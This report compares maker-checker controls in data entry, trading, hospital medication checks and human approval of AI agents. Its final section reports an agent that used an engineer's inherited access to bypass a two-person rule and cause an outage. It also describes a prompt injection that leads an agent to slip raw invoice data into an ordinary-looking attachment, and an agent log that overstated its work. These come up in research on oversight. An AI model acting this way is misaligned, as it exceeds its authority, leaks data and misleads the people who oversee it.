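Many reviewers check a payment by looking from the document to the form and back. Psychologists who study data entry call this visual checking and compare it with double entry, in which someone types the data a second time and software reports any differences.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, trained 195 undergraduates in one of three data-entry methods and had them enter 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Two-thirds of the students who checked visually got a wrong value for a common statistic calculated from the data.

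Despite a ratio like this, visual checking can still leave few errors overall. If double entry left one error in 10,000 items, visual checking would leave about 31, and more than 99% of the items would still be correct. That may be tolerable for research data, since a few wrong values often make little difference to an average. But averaging doesn't protect a bank when one of the wrong values is the amount of a large payment.

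Barchard's group has found the same advantage in other experiments, though by different margins. Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011), in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, report that visual checking left 14 times as many errors. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* is closer to a bank's maker-checker sequence, because 412 undergraduates had to find errors that the researchers had planted in entries the students had not made. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods, though slower than some. Participants who read the data aloud by themselves were often much more accurate than those who did so with a partner, so adding a second person did not by itself improve the check.

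Double entry may work because of the repetition rather than the second person. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, an account of four drug trials, cites earlier research in which double entry was superior whether one person typed everything twice or two people typed it once each. That is plausible for slips, because someone who types €120 million by mistake will rarely make the same mistake the second time. However, the comparative evidence is fairly thin. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review of 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, notes that few studies had compared the accuracy of different methods.

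Double entry also fails when people make the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. In the 412-person study, every error left by the students using double entry involved this mistake, and they sometimes introduced a new error in the process. Banks should expect the same problem, because a checker whose figure differs from the maker's may assume that the maker was right and change their own without opening the invoice. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve the differences.

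A reviewer who only confirms that every field is filled in and every format is valid does less than the students who checked by eye, who at least compared the entries with the original. Retyping the amount would expose a slip such as €120 million for €12 million, but it does not require anyone to judge whether the amount makes sense. If the treasurer had mistakenly written €120 million in the letter, two careful typists would both enter it and the software would report a match.

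### One trader and 711 warnings

An on-screen warning is meant to make people stop and check carefully. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), examined how one failed at Citigroup's London broker in May 2022, and fined the broker a total of £61.6 million two years later. The error was a share trade rather than a payment, and the regulators describe one trader acting alone, with no second approver.

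The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in only one field, which should have shown the basket's value. But a data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected, so the trader continued. Other fields on the screen showed the basket's correct value.

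A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, again because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. A final box displayed the total of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

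Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares over the next 14 minutes and lost $48 million. The trader found the mistake by checking a different system, which showed the firm's overall exposure falling when it should have been strongly positive. Raj had found the Revlon error similarly, from the movement of cash rather than the settings.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. It would explain why someone dismissed 646 warnings at once, but neither regulator reports how often this trader had seen the pop-up before. The PRA criticised the pop-up because traders could easily "click through" it. Anyone can do that even the first time they see a badly designed box, particularly if they have checked the amount and believe it is right.

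The desk's limits offer some indirect evidence. Soft warnings appeared for baskets above $100 million and for orders in a single share above $50 million. The intended basket was below both limits, so the long list of warnings should have been a sign of trouble. The wire warning in the Revlon case, by contrast, would have appeared on a correct payment too. But the client's trade that day was worth more than $1 billion. If the desk often handled trades of that size, many correct baskets would have triggered warnings, and traders would have had good reason to get used to overriding them.

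The trader's "OK" to the final box is harder to excuse, because the box showed a total more than 3,000 times too large. A warning that stated the amount probably would have stopped Raj in 2020, but this trader's response shows that such a warning can fail. A hard limit does not depend on anyone reading a warning. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets automatically since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

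### Workload and time pressure

The FCA found that the team that monitored trades after traders had sent them was understaffed and had been trying to fill a vacancy for a year. On the day of the error, another desk was covering the team's work because of planned leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about a fall in share prices and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

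More staff might have stopped the trade sooner, and the FCA says that escalating the alerts may have led to earlier cancellation. But software also hid 226 of 234 warnings from a second monitoring team, so extra people on that team would have seen the same incomplete list. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

None of the Revlon findings, the regulators' notices or the laboratory experiments compares the share of errors that payment reviewers miss on busy and quiet days. Wolfe and colleagues cite research showing that people miss more when they are tired, have been searching for a long time or respond too quickly. The same is probably true of bank staff reviewing payments, but the size of the effect is unknown.

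Extra time may also help little if reviewers spend it on the same kind of check. In the experiments by Wolfe's group, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. Retyping the amount is a better use of the time, but a checker with 480 payments to approve in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each, including time to open and read the invoice. A bank that plants test errors could measure the effect of workload by recording how many payments were waiting when a reviewer caught or missed each error.

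## What hospital double checks catch

Banks do not publish how many errors their checkers miss, but hospitals have let researchers observe nurses and count the errors their checks miss. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. One nurse reads the doctor's order, finds the vial, works out the dose and draws it up. A second nurse then checks the patient, medicine, dose, time and route (such as by mouth or into a vein), and both usually sign.

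A dose, like a payment, has an amount, a unit and a recipient, and is hard to reverse. A nurse who confuses milligrams with micrograms makes the same kind of mistake as the Bithumb employee who paid out bitcoin instead of won. Hospitals also have the same two motives as banks. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports that hospitals use a second nurse both to prevent mistakes and to stop staff from diverting controlled drugs such as opioids.

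### The rule on paper

Halligan and colleagues analysed the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All required two people to check at least some controlled drugs, 78% required this for medicines given to children, and 77% for intravenous medicines. Only 63% said the two people must check independently, which is close to a blind check, and only 26% explained how to do so or why it mattered.

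According to the researchers, hospitals may add medicines to these lists after local errors, without testing whether a second nurse would catch the next error. Deutsche Bank also introduced its "bear trap" control after a mistaken payment.

Staff may not agree on what the second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English trust whose policy was meant to make the second person confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought the signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. Two conscientious people could therefore sign for an infusion when only one had checked the pump.

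Halligan and colleagues also asked 48 medication safety officers how often practice followed policy. Only 4% answered "always", 29% answered "most of the time" and 33% answered "some of the time".

### What nurses do on a normal shift

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study her Macquarie University team published in 2021, which measured this gap at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained the procedure in detail, with a flow chart.

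Nurses independently double-checked 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%). They also double-checked another 3,296 (92.5%), but one nurse told the other at least part of what to expect. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. An auditor who counted only whether a double check took place would have put compliance at over 90%.

Staff sometimes do little of what a double check requires. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The item they performed most often was verifying the dose, which 48% did. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second checks "largely performative". A former ward researcher at Human Reliability recalls nurses joking about the "goldfish check", in which someone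 holds up a clear bag of saline from so far away that a colleague can confirm only that it contains no goldfish.

Nurses often have good reasons for cutting the check short. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. The researcher at Human Reliability also heard about a night when two nurses had 12 patients between them, two of whom needed constant individual attention. The nurses were also supposed to double-check every intravenous infusion.

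The observed figures may even overstate compliance. The same researcher watched a deputy ward sister follow every rule one morning and then, after lunch, dismiss a colleague's request for a second check.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows whether the reviewers looked at the mistake, which most published accounts of bank errors do not. It reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

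### Error rates on the wards

For doses that the Sydney hospital required staff to double-check, Westbrook's team counted 72 errors per 100 doses when the check was completed and 71 when it wasn't. The rates are high because the team counted departures from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions and the hospital's rules, whether or not they were likely to harm anyone.

This is good evidence that the checks made no large difference, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The comparison group contained only 231 doses so, allowing for chance, the true rate with a double check could have been anywhere from about 61 to 75 errors per 100. The check might therefore have prevented as many as one error in seven.

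The result was better where double-checking was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require one, and the team counted 29 errors per 100 of these doses, against 37 per 100 of the rest. The difference was statistically significant and came mainly from fewer wrong-dose errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure, and a colleague may check more carefully when the nurse has a real doubt. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful themselves. The team adjusted for experience and multitasking but didn't measure how conscientious each nurse was.

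Earlier research is no more conclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking lowers error rates. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

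Double checks may still prevent errors, even though the evidence is insufficient. In an Australian hospital trial from 1992, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that the trial's authors doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. But a bank would value that 29% reduction if each error involved millions. However, the trial relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors.

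The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, arguing that hospitals should keep using the checks selectively. ISMP disagrees with Koyama and colleagues partly about the burden of proof, because it wants stronger evidence before hospitals give up a safeguard, whereas they want evidence that the checks are worth the nurses' time.

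### A wrong vial and a wrong dose

In a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking. They planted two errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Single checking caught the wrong vial 54% of the time and the wrong dose 9% of the time. Double checking caught the wrong vial 100% of the time and the wrong dose 33% of the time.

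Anyone can catch a wrong drug by comparing the vial's label with the order, but to catch a wrong weight-based dose, someone has to calculate the correct dose. A nurse who only confirms that the syringe holds the stated number of units will approve the wrong dose, and so will a second nurse who does the same. Two-thirds of the nurse pairs missed the dose error.

The trial probably overstates what a second nurse adds. If one nurse finds 54% of wrong vials, two nurses who miss them independently should find about 79%, but the pairs in the trial found 100%. The pairs also caught 33% of wrong doses, where independence predicts 17%. The choice of drugs may explain part of this, because the double-checking group gave insulin and the single-checking group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin. The difference for the wrong dose, caught by seven of 21 pairs and two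 of 22 single nurses, was also not statistically significant.

ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* makes a distinction similar to that between slips and shared misreadings. When something outside the individual causes an error, such as a confusing label, ISMP advises redesigning the system instead of adding a check.

The design of the check can matter more than the number of people checking. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which nurses acting as second checkers used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. They caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not prompt them to check the patient's identity and 80% when it did. A bank could tell the checker to compare the account number on the form with the one on the invoice, instead of asking whether the payment is correct.

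ISMP also lists two pharmacy studies in which independent checkers caught 95% of errors. In one, researchers planted the errors, and neither workload nor time on shift affected detection. That is encouraging for banks, because checking a prepared prescription against a written order is probably closer to payment work than checking a medicine at a bedside. But most of the nursing simulations produced much lower rates, so a bank should not assume its checkers catch 95%.

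### When both nurses really do check separately

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, later tested whether double checking works when nurses follow the rule. They ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses gave some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an enforced independent double check. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

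Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of errors, and pairs doing independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence between two colleagues gives 77.5%, almost exactly the observed figure, though the match may be luck.

| | Single check | Independent double check | Prediction if misses were independent |
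|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

The whole benefit of double checking came from experienced nurses. Among those with less than five years' experience, it caught no more errors than single checking (67% against 73%, a difference that could be chance). These nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests social loafing. The first checkers in Cymek's experiments, by contrast, did not reduce their effort when someone was due to check after them.

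In her 2026 article, Westbrook says nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, because pairs did better overall in the trial. She also reports that the nurses overwhelmingly considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward.

### What a routine check turns up

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What do double-check routines actually detect?*, studied real chemotherapy checks in three Swiss hospitals. Nurses compared the order with the drug label, and observers noted whenever a nurse stopped to question something. The nurses found 28 inconsistencies in 22 of 690 double checks (3.2%).

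Only half of these were mismatches between the label and the order, such as an infusion time of 15 minutes on one and 30 on the other. Nurses noticed the other half because of what they knew about the drug, the patient or the hospital. In one case, the order gave an infusion rate for a first treatment although the patient was having the second. Comparing the label with the order would not have revealed this error if the label had been copied correctly.

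Three-quarters of the 28 inconsistencies originated in the order, and nurses corrected the order in 18 cases. A payment checker with similar knowledge might notice that the treasurer's letter itself gives the wrong amount, which double entry would not reveal. This is an advantage of having a person check, but the observations don't show that two people are needed, since one knowledgeable nurse might have spotted the same problem alone.

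Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend separating the task of matching details from that of judging whether a treatment makes sense, because matching is mechanical while judging requires a nurse to think about the patient. They did not rate how serious the inconsistencies were, and nobody knows how many others the nurses missed.

### Trials and wards side by side

The simulations and the ward observations seem to conflict, but they measure different things.

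| Setting | What researchers counted | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2018 | Wrong vials detected | 54% | 100% |
| Simulation, 2018 | Wrong doses detected | 9% | 33% |
| Simulation, 2026 | Planted errors detected | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Sydney wards, check required | Errors remaining per 100 doses | 71 | 72 |
| Sydney wards, check optional | Errors remaining per 100 doses | 37 | 29 |

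The researchers in the 2026 simulation made nurses check independently, but nurses on the Sydney wards did so for 1% of the doses that required it. An independent check could therefore catch about a third of the errors one nurse would miss, while a policy requiring one changes almost nothing. The Sydney team could not test how well independent checks work, because 36 cases were too few.

Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. This is reassuring about common errors but is weak evidence about very rare ones. If a catastrophic error happened to one child in 10,000, a unit of that size would probably see none in 40 months, and could easily see none even if the risk doubled.

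*Medication Safety in Emergency Medical Services* reports that an ambulance service in the American Midwest introduced a redesigned cross-check between team members, and that its average monthly rate of medication errors was 49% lower in the following 27 months than in the 27 months before. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the service could explain some of that fall.

A stronger result comes from a comparison of periods with and without systematic cross-checking between doctors in six emergency departments. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports 40% fewer adverse events among 1,680 patients, though the reduction was mainly in near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*. The doctors were reviewing each other's cases, not just confirming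 a dose, so this is better evidence for having a second person assess a decision than for having them sign off on it.

Comparing hospitals that happen to have different rules is less informative. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no second check were not significantly worse than those that double-checked everything. Some units may also have tightened their rules because of past errors, and some may be more willing to report them.

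The best evidence from ordinary wards may come from an English programme that began in January 2025. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) plan a trial in which groups of staff switch to a supported single check at different times, to test whether this saves money without increasing harm to patients.

### What carries over to payments

Checks in banks probably also fall short of what the procedure prescribes. A payment system can force a second person to log in, but it can't detect whether that person opened the invoice. Hospital software has the same limitation, and nurses in Sydney were somewhat less likely to double-check with the electronic system than with paper charts.

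Some obstacles to double checking on a ward matter less in a bank. A nurse has to pull a colleague away from another patient, while a payment can wait in a queue until the checker is ready. Independence should also be easier to enforce in a bank, because payment software can hide the maker's entries from the checker, whereas a nurse who walks over to help can hardly avoid seeing the syringe.

Medicines give physical clues that payments lack. A syringe holds only so much, and a nurse who has to open ten vials for one dose has a reason to stop. This protection is imperfect, because ten times the correct dose of a potent drug may still fit in one syringe. But a payment's amount field has no limit unless the bank sets one, and Citigroup's field accepted $81 trillion.

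Errors are also much more common in hospitals than in bank payments. Halligan and colleagues cite estimates that 5.6% of oral doses and 35% of intravenous doses involve an error, and the 2026 simulation contained more than one planted error for every two doses. If only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, bank checkers will probably miss a larger share of errors than these nurses did, for the reasons found in the experiments on rare targets.

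The case for dropping the second check depends heavily on how much staff time it takes. Halligan and colleagues report that double checking used 133 hours of nurses' time a day at the Sydney hospital, time that nurses could have spent caring for patients. Large payments are fewer, and each puts far more money at risk. Spending an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 payments of €12 million would take a bank about 830 hours of staff time. Preventing a single €12 million loss would save far more than those hours cost.

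## Human approval of AI agents: usage data and experiments

Suppose the Hamburg shipping company gives the shipyard invoice to an AI agent. The agent reads the treasurer's letter, subtracts the €400,000 deposit and fills in the payment form. It then pauses and shows the treasurer a message requesting approval for a payment of €12 million, which developers call a permission prompt. The agent is the maker and the treasurer is the checker. The check is non-blind because the amount is already on the screen.

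The treasurer wrote the instruction, so they know better than a bank's checker what the payment should be. But the treasurer may be the only reviewer, and the agent may have sent them 30 other approval prompts that morning, most of them for harmless steps such as opening a file.

This arrangement works only if the agent cannot approve its own requests. Agents often run with the access rights of the person who started them, so a system that compares user names may not tell the two apart. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents involving AI agents. In one from 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. No reviewer made a mistake, but the agent bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

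### Who approves a payment that an agent starts

Companies are already trying several approaches. The Payments Association, an industry body, describes one model in which the customer confirms each payment and another in which the agent pays on its own within set limits on amount, category or geography. For corporate purchasing, it describes budget rules and approval matrices, which specify who must approve what.

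Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, see a tension between AI systems, which behave probabilistically, and payment systems, which need definite rules about what counts as authorised. At present, a payment order must be traceable to a clear instruction from the account holder. With agents, they write, authorisation becomes "structural and mandate-based" (quoted in Payment Expert, 2026). For example, a treasurer might authorise an agent once to pay any invoice from a particular shipyard up to €15 million.

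When a person approves a payment limit in advance, they check the rule rather than each payment. Someone who approves a €15 million limit in January cannot notice in March that the agent failed to subtract a deposit, and the limit would not stop the payment because the gross amount of €12.4 million is below it.

Bank of England staff have raised similar questions on their blog, Bank Underground. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) asks how to identify and authenticate people and agents consistently, and how to uphold the deterministic requirements of payment law when an AI system is involved. In an earlier post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) suggested using payment systems as chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. A control there would not depend on a customer reading a prompt. These publications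 show what officials are considering, but neither a staff blog nor an IMF note binds a bank.

Cécile De Sousa, chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, told reporters that she found it hard to imagine relying completely on agents for payments, or even supervising "an army of agents". TechRound, which reported her comments, also describes trials in which customers set the parameters and an agent completes the purchase, sometimes with approval in advance.

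Customers who approve an agent's payments in advance may also have to bear the loss from its mistakes. According to CBA, a trade body for American banks, the federal law that limits consumers' liability for unauthorised transactions may not apply to those mistakes. A customer who gives someone else a card or password can be liable for payments that person makes with it, even unintended ones, and the same reasoning could apply to an agent.

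### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

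The article adds a four-eyes rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person by their face in camera footage. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

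The word "separately" suggests a more independent check than the usual bank sequence, but Article 14 does not prohibit telling the second person what the first decided. Both people also start from the match the system proposed, so a blurred image beside a similar face could mislead them both.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. For systems built into products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include making payments, so Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that pays invoices.

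### What a 97% approval rate shows

The largest data sets on permission prompts come from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

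A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous. A user who rejects all five and 25 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97% and catches every dangerous prompt. A user who rejects 30 harmless prompts and no dangerous ones has the same approval rate but catches none.

Users respond very differently when Claude Code shows them a plan of what it intends to do, rejecting 39% of plans. This is good evidence that the same people don't simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. They have more reason to read a plan than a prompt, because a plan describes a whole piece of work and there are far fewer of them. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach.

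Users' efforts to avoid prompts are a clearer sign of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Software that used a tired user's approvals to decide which prompts to stop showing would remove prompts the user had never really considered.

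### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

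The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
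|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). If a tester had also had to approve each command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through. Testers alone missed 86.4%, so adding the classifier to their review makes a much larger difference.

Part of the reason is that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have rejected 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, instead of six. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. Under Swain and Guttmann's formulas, the result is equivalent to the testers automatically repeating the classifier's miss about 62% of the time, somewhat more than at the handbook's high level of dependence. That estimate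 is rough because it is based on only six rejections.

The testers' low detection rate matters more than their misses not being independent. Even if the misses had been independent, the testers would have reduced the 116 errors only to about 100. A reviewer who independently caught 60% of errors would have reduced them to about 46.

The calculation also assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with a classifier in place. They might have paid less attention, like the students who searched circuit boards after a robot had, or more, if the classifier had spared them most of the harmless prompts.

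Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Habituation could explain the testers' decline, but Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it placed the dangerous command at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later figure may partly reflect a less careful group.

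Anthropic published the study a week before it started making the classifier the default for many customers, and used the results to justify the change. The study does not describe the dangerous commands, so it is hard to judge whether they favored the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own code. Developers whose own projects are at risk have more reason to look and are more likely to notice a command that doesn't belong, so their detection rate could be well above 13.6%.

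Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The comparison avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm.

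### Prompts that people can judge

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

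The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and spent only about eight seconds on each prompt. They still allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. About two-thirds refused to let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass or add $12 of travel insurance. Most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but that may not have been a mistake, because some people would want the call made.

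Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action individually. Yan's experiment does not establish why, but setting the rules themselves may have made them feel protected and look less carefully at each prompt. That would be a small example of the overcompensation that Sagan described.

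Some dangerous approval requests look harmless even when written in plain language. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

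The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about dangerous requests.

| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
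| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen quoted the user's restriction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user still had to decide whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

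Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the screen arranged this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either screen.

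The experiment also assumes that the statement of consequences is correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce these statements detected 89% of violations. A user who trusted the screen would probably approve some of the violations it missed.

### Work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it looked complete and passed the automatic tests but was wrong. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

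Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified the bad approvals.

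In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they had done more than run the required tests, but their extra checks were often too general. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misinterpreted it.

One task involved adding up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The mistake resembles Deutsche Bank's gross payment of 2015. Running the code on an ordinary charge would not reveal the problem. A participant had to think to test a charge with a refund of the same size, which should total zero.

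After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Similarities to payment errors

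Reviewers of agents also rely on the maker's summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Fratta likewise had Raj's summary when he reviewed the Citibank payment.

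The same researchers then designed a screen that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with green ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error, compared with 271 on the ordinary screen. Their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% on the ordinary screen, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

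All of these estimates are uncertain because they come from only 12 people, but the false confidence has a plausible explanation. The ticks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement also got a tick when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met it. Participants often justified their decisions by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Anthropic's designers worried that an agent's explanations could similarly lead their classifier to approve something, so they hide those explanations from it.

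An approval prompt can also hide what an action will do, as the Flexcube screen did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file. Like newspaper reports of payment errors, these reports leave out the cases in which a user read the prompt and refused.

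Rarity probably matters too, but the experiments do not isolate it.

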